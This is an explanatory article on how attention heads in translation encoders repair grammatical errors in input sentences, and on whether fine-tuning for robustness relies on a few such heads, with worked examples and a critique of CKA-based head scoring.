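# Attention heads that repair input errors in translation models, and whether fine-tuning for robustness relies on a few of them

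## Translation encoders, attention heads and errors in the input

Neural machine translation systems are neural networks that learn to translate from large numbers of translated examples. They often translate a sentence correctly even when it contains mistakes, such as a wrong article, a missing letter or an unnatural preposition. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) traced part of this ability to attention heads, small units in the network that carry information from one word to another. They reported that some heads, which they named "robustness heads", move the internal representation of a wrong word closer to that of the correct one, and that models with extra training on faulty sentences rely on such heads more. It is harder to determine whether a few heads make most of the repairs or whether the repairs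 are spread across the network.

### The encoder and its residual stream

Most current translation models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. The original transformer has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the source sentence and produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each piece of it. The decoder generates the translation one piece at a time, using the encoder's vectors at every step. Large language models usually have only a decoder, which receives the source sentence as part of the prompt.

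The pieces are called tokens. A common word is one token, and a rarer word splits into several. Some mistakes change the split only slightly. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, gives the example of "dancing", which becomes "danc" and "ing", while the misspelling "danceing" becomes "dance" and "ing", so the ending stays intact. Typos usually disrupt the split more. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, counted 1.25 tokens per English word on clean text for one small translation model, and 2.71 after they added keyboard typos.

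The encoder first looks up a stored vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes updates and adds them to the vectors. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions, and a feed-forward network computes an update for each position separately. The original transformer had six encoder layers with eight heads each, or 48 encoder heads in total.

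In the sentence "She bought a apple", the word "a" is wrong only because "apple" follows it. Its stored vector is the same as in a correct sentence, so nothing at its own position shows that it is wrong. Attention heads are the only part of the encoder that moves information between positions, so any repair of "a" has to go through at least one of them.

### One head at work on "a apple"

A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. Stacked as rows, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes

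softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In an invented head with d = 4, the query for the noisy word "a" gives scores of 0 with "She", 0 with "bought", 2 with "a" itself and 4 with "apple". Dividing by √4 = 2 leaves 0, 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 12.11, so the weights are 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. The head's output at "a" is the weighted sum of the four value vectors. If one component of the value vectors is 1 for a noun that begins with a vowel and 0 for anything else, that component of the output is 0.61. Another matrix maps the output to the width of the residual stream, where it is added to the vector at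 "a". That vector then contains the information that a noun beginning with a vowel is nearby, and later layers can use it.

The same head also runs on the correct sentence, "She bought an apple". If it adds the same vector u to "a" and to "an", the difference between their vectors does not change, since (x̃ + u) − (x + u) = x̃ − x. The two vectors now have more in common, however, and will be closer by most measures of similarity. So two words in the same context can become more similar without any correction. To remove the difference, the network has to add different vectors at "a" and "an". Removing it would be ideal for translation into Spanish, because the choice between "un" and "una" depends on the noun's gender, not its first letter.

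### Kinds of input noise

Researchers call errors in the source text input noise. (Noise in the training data is a separate problem. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah (2018) added a poor-quality web-crawled corpus to good training data and saw a neural system get much worse.) The standard typos are swapping two letters, dropping one, adding one and hitting a neighbouring key. Grammatical errors replace a word with another real word or a different form of the same word. Issam and colleagues used wrong articles, wrong prepositions and nouns in the wrong number, with one error per sentence where possible. The wrong word is called the noisy word, and the word it replaced is called the clean word.

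Social media text adds slang, emojis and stretched words like "gooooaaal", and it is not obvious that a translation should repair any of it. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions that human translators followed for four such datasets. The instructions differed on stretched words, capitals and abbreviations, but all four required translators to correct grammar and spelling, so there is an agreed right answer for those errors at least.

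Synthetic errors, which a program generates, let researchers compare the same sentence with and without a mistake while everything else stays equal. They are less realistic than natural errors, which people make, so researchers try to make them more lifelike. For English articles and prepositions, Issam and colleagues sampled the replacements according to statistics on grammatical errors from a shared task on error correction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator around real keyboard layouts. For instance, it swaps two letters only if a touch typist would hit them with different hands. In six of the seven languages for which they describe human ratings, people judged its typos significantly more natural than random ones.

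The evidence is less settled on whether training on synthetic errors prepares a model for natural ones. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) used such training to recover between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the translation quality lost to natural spelling errors. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a test set of real Reddit posts. One reason may be that such posts contain few misspellings. Peters and Martins cite an estimate of about 2% of English words.

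### Measuring robustness

The usual measure is the difference between two scores, one for translations of the clean sentences and one for translations of the noisy ones, both scored against the same human translations. The score now most often comes from COMET, a neural network that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained to predict human ratings of translations. It takes the source, the machine's output and a reference translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes how a multilingual encoder turns each of these texts into token vectors, a pooling layer condenses them into one vector per text, and a final network computes a score from those vectors. Peters and Martins give COMET the clean source even when the translation model had the noisy one, so that errors in the source do not also distort the metric's scores.

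Issam and colleagues measured a COMET score of 78.72 for an English–Spanish OPUS-MT model on clean European Parliament speeches, and 77.71 when the speeches contained article errors. The gap is about one point. Nishimwe and colleagues treat any difference above 0.5 as meaningful, a threshold at which the metric agrees with human rankings of two systems roughly 75–80% of the time. Because the score is an average, the gap could mean that every translation got slightly worse, or that most were unaffected and a few got much worse.

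### How fragile translation models were, and are

In early tests, input errors sharply reduced translation quality. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) swapped two letters in every German word of four letters or more. Nematus, a leading system of the time, fell from 34.22 to 3.39 on BLEU, a 100-point score for word overlap with a reference translation. With errors taken from Wikipedia edits and learners' texts, it fell to 10.68. The models tested were recurrent networks rather than transformers, and the test was severe, since even the "natural" errors replaced about 40% of the words.

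In a test closer to real use, Anastasopoulos took an ensemble of transformers that had won the 2018 English–German competition and had it translate sentences by learners of English, both as written and with a teacher's corrections. The two translations were identical for only 17.6% of the pairs, and for 32% of the pairs where the original had a single error. This is a harsh criterion, since it counts swapping one German synonym for another as a failure. The differences between error types are more informative. Wrong verb endings and agreement errors left the translation unchanged in 22% of cases, but a wrong noun did so in only 6%. Anastasopoulos suggests self-attention as one of several possible reasons why verb and agreement errors are easier to handle, since the context shows the intended form. A wrong noun often makes a valid sentence with a different meaning, and he doubts that a translation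 system should change it.

By 2024 the picture had changed. Peters and Martins corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in a standard test set and fitted a straight line to the loss. Its slope estimates how many COMET points a model would lose if every word contained an error. For English to French:

| Model | COMET on clean text | Slope, two letters swapped | Slope, one letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
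| OPUS (single language pair) | 87.74 | −71.02 | −47.42 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.11 | −21.81 | −3.60 |
| Tower (language model tuned for translation) | 88.79 | −18.70 | −2.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −1.32 |

The four models score almost the same on clean text. If the linear trend holds at low noise, swapping one pair of letters in a 25-word sentence would lower the score by about 2.8 points for OPUS and about 0.2 for GPT-3.5. None of the open models was specially trained to handle noise, and size does not explain the difference either. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size did not. The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 also appeared with natural errors. When Peters and Martins translated English tweets into German, with and without manual cleaning, the noise lowered estimated quality by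 6.54 points for OPUS and only 1.15 for GPT-3.5.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 newer open language models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, and typos lowered scores in every family, in translation as well as in other tasks. With typos in 10% of the words, the largest Gemma models lost 3.7% of their average score across tasks and the smallest lost 9.9%. Slang remains a separate difficulty, both for the models and for the metrics used to score them. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds that COMET scores often don't reflect whether a translation has caught the style of a post. For plain typos and grammatical slips at realistic rates, though, a good recent model seems to lose little. Issam and colleagues looked for heads in OPUS-MT, M2M100, NLLB and a translation version of mBART, which include relatives of both the fragile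 and the robust models.

### Attending, changing a vector, changing the translation

Saying that a head "handles" the error in "a apple" could mean that the head attends from "a" to "apple", that it changes the vector at "a", or that it changes the translation, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim about attending is easy to check because the softmax outputs the attention weights directly. It is a weak claim, though, because a weight of 0.61 on "apple" has little or no effect if the value vector of "apple" is close to zero in that head, or if another head adds the opposite vector to the residual stream.

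Researchers test whether a head changes anything by masking it, which means switching off its contribution or replacing it with an uninformative one, and running the model again. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so masking one head leaves one term out of the sum. Comparing the vector at "a" with and without the head tests the claim about the representation. Issam and colleagues do this by masking a layer's heads one at a time and measuring the word's vector as it enters the next layer. Comparing the translations tests the claim about the output. A change in the vector does not guarantee a change in the translation, because the decoder may not use the part of the vector that changed.

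Testing whether a head repairs errors requires masking it on both clean and noisy text, because masking a head that is useful for translation in general can also worsen the translation of noisy text. Suppose a model scores 79 on clean text and 78 on noisy text. If masking a head lowers these scores to 77 and 76, the head is useful, but the gap is still one point, so the head has no special connection with errors. If masking leaves the clean score at 79 and lowers the noisy score to 75, the gap grows to four points, and it is reasonable to say that the head was repairing errors.

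Masking can overstate or understate a head's importance. Setting its output to zero may put the next layers in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage exceeds what the head's normal role would explain. Replacing the output with its average over many sentences is less disruptive. Masking may understate a head's importance if later layers compensate for its absence, which researchers call self-repair, or if a second head does the same job, so that removing either one changes nothing. Masking heads in groups can expose such duplicates, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 48 encoder heads of the original transformer already make 1,128 pairs.

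## What fine-tuning on grammatical errors does to translations and to the encoder

Before looking for individual heads, Issam and colleagues trained translation models on sentences with grammatical errors and compared them with models that had no such training. If encoders repair wrong words, the repair should be easier to see in the models trained on errors.

### Four models in three versions

OPUS-MT has a separate model for each translation direction, while mBART covers 50 languages, M2M100 covers 100 and NLLB covers about 200. The text comes from Europarl-ST, a collection of transcribed and translated speeches from the European Parliament. Issam and colleagues used five directions: English into Spanish, German, Italian and Dutch, and French into Spanish. They had 31,607 training sentences and 1,267 test sentences for English–Spanish, but only 7,857 and 1,098 for French–Spanish.

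Article, preposition and noun number errors each have a separate copy of the data, containing only that type. For articles and prepositions, a program picked one such word in the sentence at random and swapped it for another of the same type. The English replacements follow statistics on real errors, but the French ones are uniformly random, so "à" turns into "malgré" (despite) as often as into "de". Some of the resulting sentences are still grammatical. For example, "She bought the apple" counts as an error if the original had "an".

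Each model comes in three versions. The base model is the published one. The noise-finetuned model was trained for up to 5,000 more steps on sentences with one type of error, paired with correct translations. The clean-finetuned model was trained the same way on the same sentences without the errors.

The clean-finetuned version is necessary because further training on parliamentary speeches makes a model better at parliamentary speeches, with or without errors. For mBART translating French to Spanish, the base model scored 68.27 COMET on text with article errors, the noise-finetuned model 73.57 and the clean-finetuned model 73.72, so familiarity with the domain can explain the noise-finetuned model's whole gain over the base model. The effect of the noise appears only in the gap between scores on clean and noisy text, which was 0.87 for the base model, 0.52 for the clean-finetuned one and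 0.11 for the noise-finetuned one. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of noise training, because the noise-finetuned model also scored about half a point lower on clean text than the clean-finetuned one.

Alam and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Fine-Tuning MT systems for Robustness to Second-Language Speaker Variations*, ran the same control with real errors. They had an OPUS-MT model translate the corrected versions of about 188,000 sentences by learners of English, taken from three corpora, and then trained it to produce those translations from the uncorrected sentences. On a separate test set with human translations into Spanish, the BLEU score for uncorrected sentences rose from 28.04 to 31.14. When they trained on the corrected sentences instead, the score fell slightly, from 28.04 to 27.83, so adapting to the way learners write did not by itself help with their mistakes.

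### How much of the gap closes

For English–Spanish, the table gives the gap between COMET scores on clean and noisy text. Each cell lists the gaps for the base, clean-finetuned and noise-finetuned versions, in that order.

| Model | Article errors | Noun-number errors | Preposition errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.85 / 0.17 | 1.05 / 0.88 / 0.23 |
| M2M100 | 1.15 / 0.99 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 1.07 / 0.08 | 1.36 / 1.00 / 0.28 |
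| mBART | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.79 / 0.76 / 0.20 |
| NLLB | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.83 / 0.60 / 0.29 |

Clean fine-tuning narrows most of the gaps a little and widens all but one of the noun-number gaps. Noise fine-tuning closes nearly all the gaps. For NLLB, it reduces the article-error gap from 0.74 points to 0.01. Preposition errors still leave gaps of 0.20 to 0.29 points, probably because the rest of the sentence does not always determine the preposition. If the text has "the report under the committee", the original could have been "by", "to", "from" or "on", and training cannot teach the model to recover which one it was.

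Wrong prepositions initially did more damage in French–Spanish, where the replacements are random. M2M100 lost 2.98 points to them before fine-tuning, 2.07 after fine-tuning on clean text and 0.36 after fine-tuning on noisy text.

Training on errors mostly did not worsen translations of clean text. M2M100 scored higher on clean English–Spanish text after training on preposition errors (77.51) than after training on the same sentences without them (77.14). Issam and colleagues suggest that the errors have a regularising effect, keeping the model from fitting its training sentences too closely. But the difference is just 0.37 points, and scores on this test vary by 0.25 points among the three M2M100 models fine-tuned on clean text, which differ only in the subset of sentences they trained on.

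All these tests used the type of error the model had trained on, so the near-zero gaps are not evidence about other types. Gains do not always transfer, even between collections of learners' texts. When Alam and Anastasopoulos trained on a single corpus of exam essays, the score on the uncorrected sentences of their test set fell from 28.04 to 25.54.

To check their results on more varied errors, Issam and colleagues used Morpheus, a program that tries other inflections of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence and keeps those that most lower the BLEU score, so a sentence can contain several errors. Across the five directions, the base models lost between 2.63 and 5.06 COMET points to these errors, the clean-finetuned models between 2.42 and 4.81, and the noise-finetuned models between 0.10 and 0.75. However, the scores of some base models on clean text differ from those in the main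 results, although the models and test sets appear to be the same. NLLB's English–German score is 65.19 in one place and 76.70 in the other, and the researchers do not explain why. Finetuning on noise reduces the losses so much, and in every direction, that the finding probably still holds, but it would be unwise to compare the Morpheus scores with the others.

### Training only the encoder

A translation model could become robust if its encoder learned to produce better vectors for faulty sentences, or if its decoder learned to translate well from worse ones. To find out which happens, Issam and colleagues trained the whole model, only the encoder, only the decoder, or only the cross-attention (the decoder's heads that read the encoder's vectors), and kept the remaining weights fixed, or "frozen". Training only the encoder closed the gap almost as much as training the whole model, but training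 only the decoder or only the cross-attention did not. They therefore kept the decoder frozen in their other experiments, including those in the table above.

This experiment concerns the robustness that training adds and does not show where a base model's existing robustness comes from. The frozen decoder also affects how to interpret the measurements inside the encoder. Because its weights do not change, the decoder still works best with the kind of vectors it received before training. The simplest way for the encoder to get a correct translation from a faulty sentence is therefore to output roughly what it outputs for the correct sentence. The training set-up is thus itself a reason to expect the representations of noisy and clean words to move closer together. An encoder and decoder trained together might learn a different solution.

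### Reading off that a word is wrong

Issam and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder first detects a wrong word and then corrects it by moving the wrong word's vector towards that of the right word. They tested detection and correction separately.

Issam and colleagues used detection probes for the first half. A detection probe is a small classifier that takes a word's vector x at one layer, computes a score w·x + b, and labels the word as wrong if the score is high enough. It learns only the weights w and the constant b, so it can detect only information that lies along a single direction in the vector space. They set aside 30% of the training sentences to train the probes, one for each layer.

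They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall R (the share of wrong words that the probe flags) into 2PR / (P + R). Accuracy would be misleading. In a 25-word sentence with one error, a probe that labels every word as correct is 96% accurate but has zero recall.

In the base models, F1 rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then mostly levelled off. At the first layer, it was already about 0.7 for English article errors but almost zero for noun-number errors.

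The 0.7 may be largely due to the way the program inserted the errors. Suppose every sentence in a text has three instances of "the" and one "a", and the program replaces one of the four at random with the other article. In three sentences out of four, a "the" becomes an "a", and the sentence then has two instances of "a", one of them wrong. A probe that flags every "a" catches 75% of the errors, and half of the words it flags are wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.6. This probe uses only the word itself, not the rest of the sentence. Real text is less regular, but "the" is the most common English article, so the same imbalance will exist to some degree. The rise after the first layer is better evidence that the encoder uses context to detect errors.

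Noun number errors offer no such shortcut, since they turn singular nouns into plurals and plurals into singulars. The probes' best F1 for these errors was 0.48 in English and 0.84 in French. Issam and colleagues attribute the difference to agreement. French articles and adjectives have plural forms, so "les rapport" is ungrammatical, while English "the report" and "the reports" are both grammatical. Even a perfect probe would miss many of the English errors, because nothing in the sentence reveals them.

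In the later layers of the noise-finetuned models, F1 fell instead of levelling off. Their peak F1 generally did not exceed that of their base models, even though they had trained on these errors. Issam and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of correction, because the probe can no longer detect an error once the vector of the wrong word resembles that of a right one.

The fall could also occur because the encoder loses the information, or stores it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, without moving the vector towards the right word. High scores in earlier layers show that the information is present there, but the probe is not part of the translation model, and later layers may not use the direction it found.

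A different probe could show whether the encoder corrects the article or just loses information about it. One could train a classifier on clean sentences to predict from the vector whether the article is "a", "an" or "the", then apply it to noisy words. If the encoder corrects a wrong "the" to "an", the prediction should change from "the" to "an" at some layer. If the encoder just loses the information, the classifier should also do badly on clean words.

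### The distance between the wrong word and the right one

For the second half of the hypothesis, Issam and colleagues measured how far the noisy words are from the clean ones at each layer. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. The vectors of the clean words form the rows of a matrix X, and those of the noisy words form the rows of a matrix Y, in the same order. After subtracting from each column its mean, one computes

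CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This is the linear form, which most studies use. The CKA distance is 1 − CKA.

CKA can also be computed from two tables. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of clean word vectors, and YYᵀ contains the same for the noisy words. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each written out as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, meaning the noisy words have the same pattern of similarities among themselves as the clean words. CKA does not directly compare a noisy vector with its own clean vector.

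In the base and clean-finetuned models, the CKA distance generally shrank from one layer to the next, but for preposition errors it fell at first and then grew in the deeper layers. The distance was smaller in the noise-finetuned models, and in most cases almost zero. Results were similar for the Morpheus errors.

The shrinking in the base models is weak evidence of correction because, as Issam and colleagues point out, two words in the same context grow more alike anyway. Comparing the noise-finetuned and clean-finetuned models is more informative. Both have the same contexts and the same extra training on parliamentary speeches, so the difference between them must come from training on errors.

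Issam and colleagues chose CKA because it does not require many more data points than dimensions. It can be computed with few data points, but its values are then too high, which makes the distances too small. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two sets of unrelated random vectors. For n vectors with d dimensions in each set, it simplifies to d / (d + n + 1). With 1,024 dimensions, a common width for translation models, and the 1,267 English–Spanish test sentences, this comes to 0.45, so random vectors would have a CKA distance of about 0.55 instead of 1. The CKA of unrelated word vectors from a real model is probably lower than 0.45, because they vary mostly along fewer directions.

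This bias cannot explain the main result, because the gap between almost zero and 0.55 is large and the bias affects the base and fine-tuned versions of a model about equally. But it does make intermediate values hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA and a control that shuffles the rows so that each vector is paired with one from a different example. In their comparison of image networks with one kind of brain recording, shuffled data scored as high as matched data on ordinary CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) extends this kind of correction to other similarity measures.

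### Differences that CKA cannot register

Rotating all the vectors in one set, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were comparing networks trained from different random initial weights. Two such networks can perform the same computation with their coordinates rotated or reordered, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also notes, so a comparison neuron by neuron would miss the similarity. But the vectors for noisy and clean words come from the same layer of the same model, and the next layer applies the same weights to both, so a rotated vector will generally have a different effect there. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues say that a measure should ignore only transformations under which one would consider two representations equivalent.

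A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and there are four sentences:

| Sentence | Clean word | Noisy word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Each noisy vector is its clean vector turned by 90 degrees. The columns already have mean zero. The entries of YᵀX are 0, −2, 2 and 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² is 8, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √8. CKA is therefore 8/8 = 1 and the distance is zero, although no noisy vector matches its clean one. The noisy word in sentence 1 has the same vector as the clean word in sentence 2. A detection probe would also fail here, because the clean and noisy words occupy the same four points.

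It would be strange for an encoder to rotate all its wrong words like this, since they pass through the same weights as the right ones. A constant offset is more realistic. Suppose the encoder adds the vector (5, 0) to the representation of every wrong word. Subtracting the column means removes this offset, so the CKA distance is again zero, even though each noisy vector lies 5 units from its clean one. But a probe would easily detect such an offset, and the probes get worse in the later layers of the noise-finetuned models. A large offset is therefore unlikely to remain there, and in this respect the two measurements support each other.

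CKA can also miss small differences. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite an earlier finding that CKA barely changes when one removes the directions along which the vectors vary least, even if a probe then performs much worse. The choice between "a" and "the" could be encoded in such a direction, while most of the variation reflects what the sentence is about. Conversely, Davari and colleagues found that moving a single vector far away greatly lowers the CKA between two otherwise identical sets. They could also raise or lower CKA at will with little effect on what a network does.

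The direct measure would be the Euclidean distance between each noisy vector and its own clean vector. Dividing it by the average distance between the clean vectors of different sentences at the same layer makes layers comparable. The result is zero only if the noisy and clean vectors are identical. In the four-sentence example, the distance between each noisy vector and its clean counterpart is 1.41 and the average distance between clean vectors is 1.61, so the measure is 0.88, while the CKA distance is zero. The version of kernel alignment in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), which scores each example separately, would not work here because it also ignores rotation.

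### Whether the encoder detects and then corrects

Issam and colleagues conclude that translation encoders naturally detect and correct grammatical errors, and that fine-tuning on errors makes this more visible. The evidence is thin for the base models. Probes find errors in these models' last layers about as well as in the middle ones, so the information that marks a word as wrong mostly persists up to the decoder. The shrinking distance between the representations of the erroneous and correct versions can be explained by the context they share.

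The case is much stronger for the noise-finetuned models, where some difference between wrong and right words clearly disappears inside the encoder. The probes get worse, the CKA distance nearly vanishes, and an unchanged decoder translates clean and noisy text almost equally well. Clean fine-tuning has none of these effects to a comparable degree.

It is less clear whether the encoder detects errors before it corrects them. In most cases the distance shrinks from layer to layer, during the same layers in which the probes improve. If detection came first, we would expect the distance to stay roughly level in the early layers and drop later.

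The vectors for the noisy and clean words may also both move to a common position, rather than the noisy one moving to where the clean one was. An encoder trained on article errors may learn to rely less on the article and more on the rest of the sentence, whether or not the article is right. That would also make the probes worse and bring the vectors together. The clean scores are evidence against the model ignoring articles altogether, since that should make its translations of correct sentences worse. But COMET may be too coarse to detect a few cases of "una" in place of "la".

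Swapping articles where both are correct would test this. "She bought the apple" and "She bought an apple" should have different encoder representations because they need different translations. But the training data includes such pairs as errors, with the same translation for both, so even a model that has learned its task perfectly might represent them the same way. A cleaner test would use sentences where only one article is possible, and check whether the fine-tuned model's vector for the noisy word is close to the base model's vector for the clean word. Issam and colleagues compare noisy and clean words only within the same model, and they use the same CKA distance to identify their robustness heads.

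## Finding the heads that pull a wrong word towards its correct form

The measurements so far compare whole encoder layers, each of which has many heads. Issam and colleagues looked for the robustness heads, which bring a noisy word closer to its clean form, by masking one head at a time and measuring how far apart the two forms were without it. They then looked at which parts of speech these heads attend to when a sentence contains an error.

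### How the scoring works

Take the heads in layer 3 of an encoder and a test set with article errors. The procedure is:

1. Run the clean sentences through the encoder and save the vector of each clean word ("an" in "She bought an apple") as it enters layer 4. These vectors form the rows of a matrix W.
2. Run the noisy sentences with one head in layer 3 masked, and save the vector of each noisy word ("a" in "She bought a apple") at the same point. These vectors form a matrix W̃ₕ.
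3. Compute the CKA distance 1 − CKA(W̃ₕ, W). This is the head's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other head in layer 3.

A high score means that the noisy words are far from the clean ones when the head is missing, so the head with the highest score is the most likely to have pulled them together. Testing every head in an encoder with 12 layers of 16 heads, such as the one in the 600-million-parameter NLLB model, takes 192 masked runs over the test set for each type of error.

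CKA compares patterns across many sentences, so each head gets a single score for the whole test set. A head that only handles "a" before a vowel could be essential in "She bought a apple" and still score low, because few article errors in the test set are of that kind.

Issam and colleagues also score heads by how much they change a word's vector in any direction. For the noisy word, this score is 1 − CKA(W̃ₕ, W̃), where W̃ comes from the same noisy sentences with no heads masked. They call the highest-scoring heads "influential heads". The earlier score differs only in comparing the masked run with the clean word instead of the unmasked noisy word.

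Issam and colleagues do not specify whether masking sets a head's output to zero or to an average, or how many of the top heads in a layer count as robustness heads. Either choice could change which heads are identified.

### The origin of the method

The influence score is adapted from *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), which measured how much one token in a sentence affects the others. Voita and colleagues encoded a sentence normally up to a certain layer, and in that layer stopped the other tokens from attending to the chosen one. They then measured how far the other tokens' vectors were from those of a normal run, using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, a relative of CKA, on more than 100,000 tokens at a time. Issam and colleagues kept the comparison before and after masking, but masked heads instead of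 tokens.

Voita and colleagues found that the vectors of frequent words changed more from layer to layer in their translation encoders than those of rare words. Parts of speech made up of frequent words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, took in a lot from their context and had little influence on other words. Articles are also very frequent, so two of the three error types affect words whose vectors depend heavily on context even in correct sentences. Masking a head may change such a word's vector a great deal whether or not the word is wrong, which matters when interpreting the head scores.

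Voita and colleagues also found that rare tokens had an extreme influence on other tokens in the first layer of the translation encoder, which they put down to overfitting. The extreme influence disappeared when they trained models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random. Random replacements are much cruder than grammatical errors, but the result shows that training on faulty input can change how much an encoder relies on particular words.

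### An example with three heads

The numbers in this example are invented. A layer has three heads, and the CKA distance between the noisy and clean words is 0.20 when all three are working.

| Masked head | Noisy word (masked) to clean word | Noisy word (masked) to noisy word (unmasked) | Noisy word to clean word, head masked for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
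| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The first column of distances contains the scores for robustness heads, and head A scores highest at 0.32. The second contains the scores for influential heads, and head C scores highest at 0.22. Head C changes the noisy word more than A or B do, but it moves it away from the clean word, since masking C reduces the distance between them from 0.20 to 0.15. The last column is a control that Issam and colleagues do not report.

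### What a high score leaves open

A score of 0.32 is hard to interpret without the unmasked distance. If that distance were 0.35 instead of 0.20, masking any of the three heads would bring the noisy word closer to the clean one, and Head A would still rank first only because it was the least harmful. The procedure selects the highest-scoring head in each layer, so it finds a candidate even in layers where no head helps.

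Subtracting the unmasked distance from each score would solve this. The order of the heads within a layer would stay the same, but a positive score would mean that the head brings the words together, and a negative score that it pushes them apart. Issam and colleagues plot the unmasked distances for each layer but do not report the head scores relative to them. This omission matters most for preposition errors in the base models, where the distance grows in the deeper layers, possibly because of the heads.

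A head can also score high because it is useful for every word, right or wrong. If a head adds the same vector u to the clean word's vector x and the noisy word's vector x̃, it leaves the difference between them unchanged. But the score removes the head only from the noisy run, so it compares x̃ with x + u. The difference becomes x̃ − x − u, which will usually be larger, even though the head did not reduce the error's effect. If u were the same in every sentence, it would not affect CKA, but a head that passes on information about the following noun adds a different vector in each one.

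Masking the head in both runs avoids this problem, as the last column of the table shows. With head A masked in both runs, the distance is 0.20, the same as with all heads working. Head A therefore adds the same information to both words, and its top score reflects only the disruption from masking it in one run. With head B masked in both runs, the distance rises to 0.27, so B does bring the noisy and clean words closer together. The published score would pick A in this example, even though B is the head that repairs errors.

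The problem is probably worst in the noise-finetuned models. Their distance before masking is usually almost zero, so masking any head that affects the word will almost always increase it. The score for robustness heads then comes close to the score for influential heads.

Finally, the score uses the word's vector right after the head's layer, so it can miss a head that contributes to a repair completed in a later layer. For example, a head in layer 2 might bring to "a" the information that the next word begins with a vowel, and the feed-forward network in layer 3 might use it to make the vector more like that of "an". The head would be essential for the repair, but its score would be unremarkable because the distance would shrink only after layer 3.

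### Which words the heads attend to

After finding the robustness heads, Issam and colleagues collected the heads' attention weights from the noisy word to the other words in the sentence. Attention works on tokens, so they first converted the weights to whole words, using a rule from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of the language encoder BERT. The rule averages the weights from the tokens of the attending word and adds up the weights to the tokens of the word it attends to. For instance, if the noisy noun "rapporteurs" splits into "rapporteur" and "s", and these attend to "the" with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the noun's weight on "the" is 0.3. If an article attends to the two pieces with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, its weight on the noun is 0.4. The weights from each word still add up to 1.

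The software library spaCy then labelled every word with its part of speech, and Issam and colleagues averaged the weights for each label. The four translation models had similar preferences for each type of error:

| Error | English source | French source |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Adjectives, nouns, proper nouns | Mainly nouns |
| Noun number | Adjectives, and determiners to a lesser degree | Adjectives and determiners |
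| Preposition | Verbs, nouns, determiners | Verbs, nouns, determiners |

Issam and colleagues explain these preferences by the grammar of the two languages. English adjectives mostly come before the noun, so the choice between "a" and "an" often depends on the adjective, as in "an important report". French adjectives mostly follow the noun, and some do not change with its gender or number, which makes them less useful for choosing an article. French articles show whether a noun is singular or plural, which would explain why determiners get more attention for noun-number errors in French than in English. Verbs and nouns often determine the preposition that follows. Issam and colleagues are less sure why determiners matter for preposition errors, but note that some prepositions are more common with definite articles, such as "on" with "the".

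Most of this is plausible, but English adjectives have no plural form, so "important" cannot show whether the noun should be "report" or "reports". The heads still attend to adjectives for noun-number errors, which suggests that grammatical usefulness is not the only reason for the pattern.

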